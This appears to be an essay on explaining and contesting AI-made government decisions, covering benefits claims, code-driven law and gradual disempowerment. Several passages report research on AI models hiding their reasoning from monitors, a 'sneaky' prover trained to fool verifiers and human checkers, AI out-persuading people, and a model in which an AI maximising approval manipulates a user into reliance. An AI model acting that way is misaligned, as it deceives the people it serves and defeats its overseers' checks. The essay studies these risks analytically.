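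An author could read from an AI-written script in a video, but would find it harder to fake answers to questions at a blackboard. A benefits agency could likewise question the officials who sign its refusals. If an official cannot answer a claimant's questions about a letter she signed, she probably did not decide the claim.

### Why a benefits decision is different

No proof checker can establish whether the claimant qualifies for a disability benefit, because a proof starts from agreed assumptions and the claimant and the agency disagree mainly about the facts. A program could check that an official applied the rule correctly to the facts she recorded, but not whether the physiotherapist tested the right patient or how much weight a report from March should have after a relapse in May.

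Without a proof checker, even an excellent system can produce a convincing argument that contains a mistake. OpenAI's October release originally included progress on the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem, but that result was retracted because of a sign error. The same model also proved the Unique Games Conjecture. In mathematics somebody will usually find such an error, because the whole argument is on the page and many people want to know if it is right. Few people would study the refusal of one person's claim that closely.

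An explanation to the claimant also has to match the agency's actual reasons for refusing her. A new argument for refusal, however good, would not tell her what those reasons were. O'Donnell's proof, by contrast, completely justifies the refutation whether or not it resembles the way any AI found it.

The claimant may find an AI's reasons easier to understand than a mathematician would, because the main reasons for a disability decision usually concern things she knows about, such as how long she can stand and what her doctor wrote. She doesn't need a long explanation to understand that the agency relied on an old report. But she may find the reasons hard to verify, whereas in mathematics it can be easy to establish that an AI is right even when it is very hard to understand why.

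### Why better systems might explain better

A more capable system might be easier to understand because it is also better at explaining. Fortnow notes that a reader stuck on a proof can now ask AI for help with the difficult step, whereas the last resort used to be writing to the authors. He also found that Claude wrote up proofs better than the unreleased OpenAI model that had discovered many of them. Mazor and Pass came up with the main ideas of their short proof themselves, but used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem and explore approaches.

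AI can also simplify the reasons themselves. The proof in *Noise Stability on the Hypercube* (2026) at first depended on extensive numerical calculations. After repeated exchanges with ChatGPT, the author replaced the calculations with ordinary mathematical arguments and no longer needed one of the two earlier papers the proof had relied on. But people sometimes have to do the simplifying. For *Product Expansion of Random Codes via Analytic Techniques* (2026), ChatGPT supplied a proof that was "not readily understandable", and the authors restructured and rewrote it.

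The benefits claimant could gain more from this than mathematicians do. Vredenburgh limited the right to explanation partly because of the cost of tailoring a full account to each person, but a language model could do this for very little. It could explain the refusal in the claimant's first language, start again if she got lost, and keep answering her questions. She could ask why the relapse made no difference, which a standard letter might not mention. If these answers were accurate, many people would understand AI decisions better than they ever understood those made by officials.

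### When the explanation is not how the system decided

Those answers might be clear and still fail to describe what led to the refusal. People often see only an edited version of an AI's work, even when that work is public. Smithsonian magazine reports that when OpenAI's model solved an 80-year-old mathematical problem earlier in 2026, the company published a rewritten summary of the model's reasoning instead of the original, and mathematicians rewrote the proof. This did no harm, because readers could judge the proof itself. But a claimant who received a rewritten summary of why the system refused her could not tell what had been changed.

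Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, but these steps are becoming less useful for finding a system's real reasons. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without any visible reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. The institute says that other ways of monitoring models cannot yet fully replace reading their reasoning.

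An OpenAI study from November 2026, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that a model's ability to reason without writing anything down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from huge amounts of text. If so, hidden reasoning is largely a side effect of making models more capable, and developers may find it hard to avoid without giving up capability.

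People also do most of their thinking without writing it down, so hidden reasoning does not prove that an explanation is false, but the agency has to test the explanation in some other way. Suppose the system's stated reason for refusing the claim is the physiotherapist's report. The agency can remove the report from the file and run the system again. If the system now grants the claim, the report probably mattered. If it still refuses, the explanation may be false, or a second reason may have been sufficient by itself. The agency could then remove the evidence for both reasons and see whether the result changes.

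### Why feeling convinced is weak evidence

A system that is very good at explaining is probably also very good at persuading, so claimants might reasonably trust an explanation that stands up to their questions and could still be misled. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. An AI that persuasive could perhaps also talk claimants out of appealing a decision.

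An invented example shows how an explainer's skill at persuasion makes being convinced weaker evidence that a decision was right. Suppose the agency refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly. A clumsy explainer convinces 60% of the people rightly refused but only 10% of those wrongly refused, because people usually notice the flaws in its false explanations. Of the 550 people it convinces, 10 were wrongly refused, or about 2%. A brilliant explainer convinces 95% of the people rightly refused and 90% of those wrongly refused. Of the 945 people it convinces, 90 were wrongly refused, or almost 10%. That is close to the error rate among all 1,000 refusals, so someone who finds the brilliant explainer convincing has learned very little about whether it is right.

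Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, raise a similar worry on legal grounds. They identify four purposes of giving reasons in law: it leads to better decisions, helps people defend their rights, respects the people involved as agents, and strengthens the authority of whoever decides. They argue that the practice works mainly by putting pressure on a human decision-maker, who takes more care because she will have to explain herself, and that this pressure doesn't work on a machine. They conclude that explanations given to the people affected by AI decisions do little for the first three purposes but are very effective at strengthening the decision-maker's authority, and so may leave those people worse off.

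This seems too pessimistic about defending one's rights, since a claimant who learns that the agency relied on an outdated report can send a newer one, whatever the machine feels. But the worry about authority is serious, because an agency might judge its explanations by how few people appealed. It would then gradually select the most persuasive explanations, and its staff might sincerely believe that claimants were coming to understand the decisions better.

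### Training a system to be checkable

Researchers have tried to train systems to write solutions that others can check, not just believe. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI did this with school mathematics problems. A weaker model, the *verifier*, learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A stronger model, the *prover*, played two roles. In the "helpful" role it was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepted. The researchers then retrained the verifier on the new solutions from both roles and repeated the process.

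As training went on, people with little time to read the solutions became more accurate at judging the helpful ones but less accurate at judging the sneaky ones. Training the model to fool the verifier therefore also made it better at fooling people. When the researchers rewarded the prover only for correct answers, its accuracy improved about twice as much, but people found its solutions harder to check.

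Later work on decoupled prover-verifier games divides the task to try to avoid this loss. One model finds the answer, and another learns to rewrite the solution in a form that a verifier can check, so the first model can be as accurate as possible. But the rewritten solution may have little to do with how the first model got its answer. This is harmless for a school mathematics problem, but in the benefits case it would bring back the problem of the official who searches the file for a reason to support a refusal that the system has already made.

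The agency could solve that problem by basing its decision on the rewritten solution. For each claim it did not grant at once, the system would write the best case for paying the claimant and the best case for refusing her, citing pages in her file. An official who had not seen the system's own verdict would read the file and both cases, then decide. The considerations that persuaded the official would be the real reasons for the decision, wherever they came from. A clever argument might still mislead her, but she would have an equally clever one for the other side and could check the cited pages. The agency could measure how often such arguments fool officials by planting flawed cases, as in the test for rubber-stamping.

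### Depending on whoever interprets the system

If claimants cannot interpret a system themselves, they have to rely on someone who can. Pamuk thinks that disclosing how a system works gives people too much technical detail about inputs and calculations and too little of the background they need to interpret it. Experts have to select and explain the details, and they often work for the company that built the system. Government officials may depend on the same experts, who can then influence both the agency and the public without answering to either.

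AI mathematics offers two examples of this dependence. OpenAI published proofs without first making them understandable, and left mathematicians to race one another to explain them. Anthropic let two researchers write up a breakthrough by its model before announcing it, and paid them for the work. Aaronson points out that explaining proofs for OpenAI may be thankless, and that Anthropic's approach lets a private company choose which mathematicians speak for its AI.

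Moshkovitz and her colleagues also used an OpenAI model to understand an OpenAI proof. This was fairly safe because a Lean proof had already confirmed the result and they knew enough to notice a misleading explanation. A claimant who asked an agency's chatbot why the agency had refused their claim would have neither protection.

Pamuk's worry about telling people what to change also applies to whoever interprets the system. Many different changes would usually have reversed a decision, and whoever chooses which ones to mention can steer what a person does next. This worry is most convincing when the advice concerns how to live, as it did for the parents whom a child-protection system might tell to move house. The claimant, by contrast, wants to know which evidence to dispute and isn't being asked to change how she lives. The agency could also let her choose which changes to test. She or her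 adviser could ask what the system would have decided without the physiotherapist's report, or with a doctor's letter dated a month later. She would still depend on the agency to run these tests honestly, so an outside body should be able to repeat them.

### What a layperson could still be given

However capable the system is, the agency could give the claimant three things she can use without understanding how the system works. The first is the grounds for the refusal, stated as facts about her case and the rule they bear on. Naming a law is not enough. In 2025 the US State Department began using an AI tool to search foreign students' social media posts for support for terrorist organisations. Pamuk reports that about 1,400 visa revocations followed within six weeks. The government at first cited a 1952 immigration statute and later mentioned only a criminal-records check, and it did not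 show students the evidence against them. A student who knew which post had led to the revocation could have explained that it was a joke or that somebody else had written it.

The claimant could also learn what would have changed the result. She would then know which evidence is worth disputing and could test the stated grounds. If the agency gives the physiotherapist's report as its reason, but would have refused her claim without it, she can demand to know what else counted against her.

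The remaining safeguard is a check by someone who did not write the explanation and gains nothing from her accepting it, such as a tribunal or an adviser with an AI system from a different company. This would not give her the certainty that Lean gives mathematicians, because the reviewer would also have to judge uncertain evidence. But a reviewer who decides from the file before reading the agency's explanation cannot be swayed by how well the agency writes.

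These requirements would prevent some correct refusals. The system might identify an invalid claim through inferences that no official could confirm, just as the prover solved more problems when nobody had to check its work. If the agency lets the system grant claims without review and pays whenever nobody can state checkable grounds for refusing, it will pay some people who do not qualify. But under this policy the requirements can only turn refusals into payments, so the lost accuracy costs taxpayers money without depriving anyone who has a valid claim. A hospital cannot adopt the same policy when it allocates scarce organs, as in Tom's case.

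## Law as public text, as code and as statistical prediction

So far the benefits agency's system has applied a statute that anyone could read. The agency could turn the statute itself into software, or stop applying rules and act on predictions instead. Either change would affect what every claimant can argue about.

The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt (2020), in *Code-Driven Law*, examines what happens when governments write rules as computer code. Her research project, COHUBICOL, compares this with law as text and law as prediction. In COHUBICOL's *Three types of normativity*, *normativity* means the expectations of one another that let people act meaningfully, whether or not those expectations are morally good. Law can create them in three ways:

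1. *Text-driven.* People follow a written rule. They can disagree about what its words mean, and an independent court settles the disagreement and gives reasons.
2. *Code-driven.* The rule carries itself out. Programmers have to choose one meaning for every term before the software can run, so they fix the rule's interpretation and its application when they write it.
3. *Data-driven.* Software uses patterns in past cases to predict what people will do or what a court would decide, and the predictions steer people. Nobody has to state a rule.

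An agency can combine code with statistical prediction. For example, one program might estimate the probability that each claimant is committing fraud, and another might stop a claimant's payments whenever that probability passes a fixed threshold.

### One rule in three forms

Suppose the woman with the bad back gives up on the disability benefit and claims an unemployment benefit. The statute reads: "Benefits may be refused where the claimant failed without good cause to seek work." In June her sister goes into hospital without warning. The claimant looks after her sister's children for four weeks and applies for no jobs.

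If officials apply the written rule, she can dispute nearly every part of it. She might argue that she did seek work, because she phoned a former employer, or that a family emergency is a good cause. Because the agency *may* refuse benefits but does not have to, she can ask for leniency even if both arguments fail. Suppose an official refuses her anyway, reasoning that the children's father could have taken leave. On appeal, a tribunal rules that emergency childcare is a good cause if nobody else was available, and finds that the father was abroad. This settles her case, and the next claimant can cite the ruling.

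To turn the rule into code, programmers have to replace its words with facts a computer can check. They might write:

refuse if (applications logged in the past 28 days < 4) and (excuse is not certified illness, bereavement or jury service)

Her phone call no longer counts because she did not log it, and the list does not include her reason for not applying. The program also removes the discretion that the word "may" gave, since it refuses everyone who meets the conditions for refusal. Whoever wrote the list decided what "good cause" means months before her sister fell ill. Within the system, she can dispute only the data, for instance by proving that she did log four applications. To argue that the list is too short, she needs a court that will compare it with the statute.

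Hildebrandt expects code to produce many such disputes, because programmers cannot foresee every situation. They could add emergency childcare to the list, but the next claimant might have missed interviews because a flood closed the only road out of her village. Hildebrandt also fears that legislatures will respond to the extra litigation by restricting appeals. The agency could then apply an arbitrary rule consistently, and no court could correct it.

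In the data-driven version, engineers train a system on 200,000 past decisions. The agency refuses a claim if the system estimates a probability above 80% that an official would have found no good cause. "Good cause" is then only a label that officials attached to past files. The claimant can correct her data or question the system's error rate, but she has no interpretation of "good cause" to argue against. If the system is opaque, she cannot tell whether her sister's illness affected the decision.

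Old files can also become a poor basis for prediction when circumstances change, and Hildebrandt points out that predictions can change the behaviour they are meant to predict. Once claimants learn that logging many applications lowers their risk of refusal, some will send pointless ones, and the number of applications will be a weaker sign of who is really looking for work.

### Whether law depends on text

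Hildebrandt argues in *The mode of existence of text-driven positive law* that the rule of law owes much to writing. Someone who gives an order face to face can correct a listener who misunderstands it, but the writer of a rule is usually absent, so readers have to interpret it themselves. A government that publishes a statute therefore loses some control over its meaning, and an independent court can hold the government to a reading it dislikes. Hildebrandt claims that text makes this possible but not automatic, and that people should not assume it will survive a move to code or statistics.

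One objection is that communities without writing also argued about their customs and had respected people settle disputes. Hildebrandt replies that these communities had norms but not "unwritten law", an idea that makes sense only where written law exists. This reply seems to depend partly on how law is defined, since a villager could still contest an elder's ruling. Dictatorships also have plenty of written law that nobody can safely contest, so independent courts seem to matter at least as much as text.

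Written law still gives people a standard outside the software, which is hard to replace. Australia's Robodebt notices were unlawful because the government had no legal basis for calculating debts as it did. If its averaging program had itself been the law, there would have been no separate rule to make the notices unlawful. This is a good reason to give a written statute authority over the code, but it does not rule out using code.

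Defenders of code can say that it is consistent and lets people know the result in advance. The claimant could have entered her situation into the program before agreeing to look after the children, and learned that she would lose her benefit. Under the written rule, she had to guess what an official would accept. Vague words also hide discretion, since an official might excuse a mother who stays at home with sick children but not an aunt, and never mention the difference.

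Hildebrandt answers that law should be just and serve the purposes for which legislators made it, as well as being certain, and that courts have to balance these aims when they conflict. This reply is convincing for "good cause", which legislators presumably left vague because they could not list every good excuse. It is less convincing for a rule that pensions start at 67, which code could express with almost no loss of meaning.

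### Judgments written by language models

Language models do not fit neatly into Hildebrandt's classification because they learn from data but also read and write text. A model could read the claimant's letter about her sister, compare her case with earlier rulings and write a judgment that she could appeal. Some judges already use such models. Radboud University mentions a Dutch judge who used ChatGPT to work out damages. In *AI-Judicial Simulation*, Akdemir, Lim and colleagues (2026) describe "simulated judgments", which a model helps to write while a human judge keeps final control and responsibility.

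Two evaluations of such drafts reached different results. In *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025), respondents rated chatbots' draft judgments above human ones on several qualities, including comprehensiveness and accuracy. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports much worse results on the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. Judges found basic errors of legal logic, and one said of a model's work that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". When the researchers had another model grade the answers, its marks differed substantially from the judges'. Both studies tested models that are now well behind the best, so their results are weak evidence of how well AI can draft today.

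Experiments on how models decide are more informative about "good cause". In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run with 31 American federal judges. It used an imaginary appeal by a war criminal, varying how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The human judges were somewhat influenced by sympathy, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones*.

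In another of Posner's experiments, human judges and GPT decided which state's law applied to a dispute. The judges gave inconsistent answers and sometimes made mistakes. According to the paper, as quoted in a Hacker News discussion, GPT followed the law equally well whether it was a precise rule or a vague standard. The judges followed the precise rule somewhat more often than the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant.

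Posner and Saran think human judges' apparent weakness compared with the model in these results is really a strength. In a passage that the American judge Cynthia Norton quotes, they argue that judges can depart from a rule when following it would have bad consequences. They also note that GPT decided much as law students did.

The war crimes experiment does not show that a model would apply "good cause" badly. A war criminal's likeable personality has no bearing on his guilt, so a judge should probably ignore it. But the sister's illness is directly relevant under the benefit rule, so a model that follows the law closely should take it into account, provided it treats a vague phrase as an instruction to look at the circumstances.

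A consistent model can also embody a controversial choice. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes a study in which five AI systems gave 158,388 pieces of advice on whether someone should break a contract to take a more profitable offer if the other side would be fully compensated. In the basic version of the question, GPT-5 always recommended breaking the contract, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. If models differed as much over the meaning of "good cause", whoever chose an agency's model would be making an important legal decision, perhaps without realising it.

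### A ruling or a prediction of one

If a model writes a judgment refusing the claimant a benefit, the same wording could be a ruling on what the law requires or a prediction of what a judge would write. Hildebrandt explains that some words change people's legal position, as "I declare you husband and wife" does at a wedding, but only when the speaker has the legal power to use them. A law student could write the same judgment as an exercise without affecting anybody's benefit. A legislature might give a system's output legal effect, though COHUBICOL's *Data-driven law* leaves open whether such output can or should count as law.

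Giving a prediction legal force would not by itself make it a good ruling. If tribunals have usually accepted childcare as a good excuse from women but not from men, an accurate prediction would repeat this bias, whereas a judge should correct it. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1897 that by "the law" he meant prophecies of what courts will do. That definition is useful to a lawyer advising a client, but a judge who adopted it would be trying to predict her own decision.

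Language models may be able to do more than predict judges' decisions. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes how models first learn to predict text, and how developers then use feedback from people and other AI systems to train them to follow written specifications. A developer could try to train a model to apply the law correctly instead of copying past decisions. It would be hard to tell whether this had worked, because when the model departs from past decisions, those decisions can't be used to determine whether the model or the judges were right.

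Judges also make law when they decide new questions, which is partly why *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* (2023) argues against automating them. When the tribunal accepted emergency childcare, it committed itself to treating later claimants the same way. A model that writes each judgment from scratch is not bound by its earlier ones. The agency could bind it by publishing the judgments and requiring the system to follow them or explain why a new case differs. The judgments would then work much like case law, and people could argue about what they mean.

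*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes a more cautious use, in which a model checks whether a judge's decision plausibly extends earlier cases. It notes that letting the model decide would be the obvious final step, but that there may be representational or humanistic reasons to keep human judges. For the unemployment claim, the check could show the tribunal that it had treated an uncle more harshly than an aunt. It would be less useful for a new kind of excuse, where a good decision might look like a departure from earlier cases.

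### When government becomes mysterious again

Many agencies rely on opaque predictions without producing a judgment. Sarid and Ben-Zvi, in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, argue that this harms individuals and public life. They are concerned with predictions that nobody can independently verify when an agency receives them. Their argument excludes face-recognition matches, because a person can compare the photographs.

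They argue that giving an individual reasons respects her *agency*, her capacity to understand and judge what the state does to her. They reject the defence that officials can explain a system's design instead. That would be like an official explaining why she refused a claim by describing only how she got her job and how carefully she avoids bias.

Sarid and Ben-Zvi, like Maclure, reject the defence that human brains are just as opaque as AI. They reply that administrative law requires only the considerations that actually moved the official, which people can usually state. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the US Supreme Court examined why the government wanted to ask about citizenship in the census and found that the official reason was contrived.

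An agency might reply that it has a *second-order reason*, meaning a reason to rely on the system without knowing the reasons for a particular result. Agencies do sometimes act on such reasons, for example when the evidence is balanced and they have to decide quickly. Sarid and Ben-Zvi think this excuse fails for opaque predictions, because the prediction rests on something that favours refusing the claim, and the agency acts on it without being able to tell the claimant what it is.

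Their argument about public life draws on the sociologist Max Weber, who called the modern world *disenchanted*. He meant that people believe they could find out how things work if they wanted to, even if they don't already know. Sarid and Ben-Zvi worry that opaque predictions could reverse this. As more people are refused benefits or bail for reasons nobody can discover, they may come to feel that mysterious forces govern them. Some people already describe themselves online as "blessed by the algorithm". The sense of mystery would come from calculations that humans cannot understand, rather than from magic or religion as it once did.

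Sarid and Ben-Zvi present this as a possible danger and accept that better public services may outweigh the harm. Their evidence for it is thin. Phrases like "blessed by the algorithm" show how people talk, mostly about commercial services, but they don't show that people have come to see the state differently. Bureaucracies also baffled people long before machine learning, although a lawyer or a determined journalist could often find out what had happened.

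Their concern about public life is also about how people experience the state, and a persuasive chatbot could improve that experience by giving claimants clear but false explanations. The argument about respecting each person's agency therefore seems stronger, because false explanations would not respect that agency.

### Justifications that a court could test

One response is to make AI systems give reasons that a court could assess. Kolt and colleagues survey research on *legal alignment*, which means designing AI systems to follow legal rules, use legal methods of interpretation and borrow legal structures such as a trustee's duty of loyalty. They suggest requiring AI systems to justify their decisions on legally valid grounds, as people expect of human officials. This might keep systems within acceptable limits even when they are too advanced for people to oversee directly. Kolt and colleagues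 present legal alignment as a minimum, not a complete solution.

For the unemployment claim, a valid justification would state which facts the system accepted, how it interpreted "good cause" and why the tribunal's earlier rulings did not help the claimant. She might still not understand how the system works, but she could reply that the father was abroad. Hildebrandt wants people to have a right to such a justification, to an explanation of the software and to an appeal to an independent court.

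A justification can be legally valid and still not be the real reason for a decision. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that current methods of explaining AI often fail to capture why a system produced its output. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs*, points out that American agencies must give their true reasons, not plausible ones made up afterwards. If an agency's stated reason is bad, a court normally sends the decision back to the agency instead of looking for a better reason to uphold it.

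Courts could treat an AI system's refusals in the same way, upholding or overturning each one based on its stated reason. This would not prove that the reason had produced the refusal, but the agency could check by changing the relevant fact and running the system again. The agency could not easily test an official this way, because the official would soon notice what was being tested.

In close cases, such as Tom's place in the queue for a kidney, more than one result may be defensible, but the system would still select one.

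### What administrative law suggests about delegation

That remaining choice raises the question of what an agency should delegate. Caputo looks for guidance in American administrative law, which deals with a similar problem. Congress creates agencies that know more about their subjects than it does and may drift from the purposes it gave them. Caputo's examples concern using AI to govern AI, such as setting the level of risk at which a company must test a new model, but the same principles could apply to decisions about benefits.

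Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be especially explicit when it delegates questions of great importance. By analogy, legislators could explain the purpose of the good-cause exception and state that a system may help to apply it. Sarid and Ben-Zvi think such express permission would help. If a statute tells an official to assess a person's circumstances, she will struggle to explain how accepting a prediction she does not understand counts as doing so.

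American agencies also have to consider all the evidence before them and give reasons, which lets judges check their work without being experts. They must normally publish proposed rules and consider the public's comments. A benefits agency could do the same before it adopts a model, by publishing the model's decisions in several hundred test cases about good cause. Claimants' groups could then object if the model nearly always rejected family emergencies.

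In 2024 the US Supreme Court ended the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. If judges need not accept an expert agency's interpretation of "good cause", they have no better reason to accept the one built into its software. This fits Hildebrandt's view that an independent court should make the final decision.

The comparison has limits, some of which Caputo acknowledges. American administrative law is vague in places and changing quickly. Courts also review only a small share of agencies' decisions, but officials have a reason to follow the law in the rest because they can lose their jobs for ignoring it. An AI system doesn't have that incentive, so the agency would have to check many more of the system's decisions than courts review of the agency's.

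*Judicial Requirements for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) recommends using AI for simple, repetitive cases and as a "sparring partner" for human experts in complex ones. Following this approach, the benefits agency could let the system decide claims that closely match an earlier ruling and send claims with new kinds of excuse to an official, whose published decision the system must then follow. But if the system also decides which excuses are new, it may mistake an unusual case for a familiar one. The claimant should therefore be able to send her case to an official by pointing to something the earlier rulings did not consider.

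## Whether duties to give reasons would slow a gradual loss of human influence

When one agency lets an AI system decide claims, a claimant can still go to a tribunal, write to her representative or vote against the government. But the tribunal, the ministry and the tax office might hand over their decisions too, each because a system makes fewer mistakes than its staff. Each step might look reasonable by itself, but together they could leave people with little say in how the state treats them.

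In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) use the title phrase to mean the slow loss of human influence over institutions as AI takes over the roles through which people steer them. They argue that this could happen without a hostile act by any AI system, even if each system does exactly what its operators ask.

### Why a state might stop needing its citizens

People influence the state openly by voting, protesting and going to court. Kulveit and colleagues think people may get even more influence, less visibly, from the state's need for their work, taxes and cooperation. Governments that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. "Rentier states", which rely largely on income such as oil revenue, need their citizens less and can more easily ignore them.

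AI could reduce this need. If AI systems produce most of a country's wealth, the government can raise most of its taxes from them. If they run surveillance and weapons, the government no longer has to worry that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd. And if they draft, interpret and apply the law, fewer people can soften it. A benefits officer who thinks the twenty-minute test is cruel can give a claimant the benefit of the doubt, complain to her union or talk to a journalist, whereas an AI system that applies the test does none of these things.

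The process can then reinforce itself. When an institution replaces people because AI is better or cheaper, it loses less by ignoring them, and they have less power to resist the next replacement. Some remedies only recreate the problem elsewhere. If the state taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, citizens would rely on a state that no longer needed them.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only feedback that makes matters worse, and overlooks that people notice what is happening to them, organise, resist and change course. Kulveit and colleagues consider this reply but think companies and states would use their growing power to weaken the resistance. The public response to Australia's Robodebt scheme gives Jedlička some support, but that scheme's faulty rule was easy to explain. People resisting a system that nobody understands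 would have less evidence to use against it, and a duty to give reasons might provide some.

### Reasons as a safeguard

The case for treating reason-giving as a safeguard has four premises:

1. People keep their influence over an institution only if some of them can judge its decisions and dispute them effectively.
2. A duty to give reasons to people keeps some of them able to judge.
3. Reasons show people that they can dispute a decision, and on what grounds.
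4. The duty makes it costly to delegate decisions that nobody can follow.

Therefore a duty to give reasons slows the loss of human influence.

Danaher argued that procedures are legitimate only if the people they govern understand them. The argument that duties to give reasons would slow a gradual loss of human influence is instead a prediction, so it needs evidence. Robodebt supports its first premise, but it is only one case.

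There is some evidence that people's ability to judge weakens. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) collects studies in which users took fluent writing or citations as a sign that an answer was accurate. Experienced programmers who supervised AI agents assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

It is less clear that giving reasons would prevent this loss of influence. Explanations help mainly when an answer is easy to check, and according to research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), they can also make people rely on AI too much. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also helps, but *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) notes that people like and trust this arrangement less. So the second premise is plausible if officials have to work out reasons for themselves, but doubtful if they only read AI-generated reasons.

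The third premise is supported more by theory than by measurement. Kolt and colleagues say that giving reasons partly makes up for the public's inability to watch officials as they decide. Abiri adds that people also need a known way to object, an impartial review by a fixed date and a remedy that corrects the decision. Institutions should then report publicly how these objections have changed their rules.

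The fourth premise is the weakest. As in American credit law, a duty to give reasons excludes complex models only if regulators reject approximate explanations. A language model can write a convincing letter for almost nothing, so a duty that any convincing letter satisfies would hardly discourage delegation. The duty becomes burdensome only when the institution has to show that its stated reasons actually led to the decision.

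### An interest in understanding what governs us

The right to reasons usually belongs to one person who faces one decision. Gradual disempowerment harms everybody and could come about through thousands of decisions that nobody complains about. *Cognitive sovereignty*, an interest Bygrave describes in *Machine Learning, Cognitive Sovereignty and Data Protection Rights*, fits this harm better. It is a person's ability and entitlement to understand, with reasonable accuracy, their surroundings and their place in them, especially as these affect their choices.

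Bygrave takes the term "cognitive sovereignty" from the sociologist Ulrich Beck, who worried that people could no longer tell what was dangerous without relying on experts. Beck seems to have thought that people have cognitive sovereignty only when they can rely mainly on their own knowledge and experience. Bygrave considers this unrealistic and focuses on whether people can get reliable knowledge from others and use it, which depends partly on whom they know. The claimant doesn't need to understand the agency's system herself if a welfare adviser can explain it to her.

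The entitlement rests on human dignity, because people learn who they are partly by understanding the world and their place in it. It is also practical, because people who do not understand their surroundings have trouble avoiding danger. Bygrave says the interest is a matter of degree and that groups can have it too. A neighbourhood or an ethnic group may need to know how a system treats its members, even if none of them wants to contest a particular decision.

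The interest in "cognitive sovereignty" helps the safeguard argument in two ways. It explains why a claimant who waives her own right to reasons does not settle the matter for everyone else, and it covers institutions that never send refusal letters, such as a ministry that lets AI draft its regulations. But the interest is so broad that it gives little guidance on what an agency must do. Bygrave accepts that the term is cumbersome and defends it partly as useful rhetoric against organisations that want to keep their methods secret.

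### Evidence from real conversations

The best data on disempowerment so far concern individuals, not institutions. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026) reports on 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations. One model filtered out plainly irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

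The ratings measured whether a conversation could distort the user's beliefs, and whether the user handed the AI moral judgments, or actions that ought to express their own values. In one pattern, users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner and apparently sent the AI's messages word for word.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The researchers saw signs that distorted beliefs had taken hold in 0.048% of conversations, and that people had acted against their own values in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, since people who regret following advice may never return to say so. When the researchers included moderate cases, the risk appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and under 1% of those about software.

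In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, but the kind of person who leaves ratings may have changed. Users approved of the moderate and severe cases more often than average.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that if people working with AI stop applying their own values but still outperform people working alone, more and more important work may fail to reflect human values. The study did not test this hypothesis, and none of this evidence shows that a state or a court is losing touch with the people it serves. The result about approval is more directly useful, because it suggests that an agency could not find out whether its officials were still thinking for themselves by asking if they liked the system.

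Sharma and colleagues also distinguish losing a skill from losing power, which narrows the second premise. Someone who relies on satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars has lost a skill, but not necessarily any power. Likewise, an official who forgets how to calculate a payment by hand has lost little that matters here. But if she can no longer tell whether a refusal is fair, the public has lost someone who could have objected to unfair ones.

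### When advice shapes the person who approves it

A government might answer all these worries by requiring a person to approve each decision. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, uses a mathematical model to show how that safeguard can fail. Let *ε* be the share of a person's behaviour that currently follows an AI's advice. After each round of advice,

new *ε* = (1 − *δ*)*ε* + *η*(1 − *ε*)

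Here *η* is how much the latest message builds reliance, and *δ* is how quickly reliance fades. The AI's reward is the person's approval. In each round, the AI can give either the most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that makes the person rely on the AI more.

In Oberman's main example, reliance does not fade, and a message that builds it costs the AI 0.1 points of approval. If the person starts with no reliance, the message raises *ε* by 0.01. People who rely on an adviser question it less and rate it higher, so the AI gains 0.01 points in every later round. It values each round at 95% of the one before. If the relationship has no end, the gain is worth

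0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + …) = 0.19

This is more than the 0.1 lost, so the AI does better by building reliance. In a session of 15 rounds, only 14 rounds remain after the first, and the gain is 0.097, which is less than the loss. With 16 rounds, the gain rises to 0.102, which is enough to exceed it. With these numbers and no time limit, the AI does best by building reliance for 64 rounds, until the person follows its advice about 47% of the time, and then giving the most helpful answers.

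Nobody would notice anything wrong with any single message. Human approval fails as a safeguard because the AI's strategy increases that approval. Oberman finds that two other measures help. A limit on *ε* that the conversation cannot change restricts how much more control the person can lose, and wiping the AI's memory often enough removes its incentive to build reliance. Neither undoes the effects of earlier advice, and both give up some useful help.

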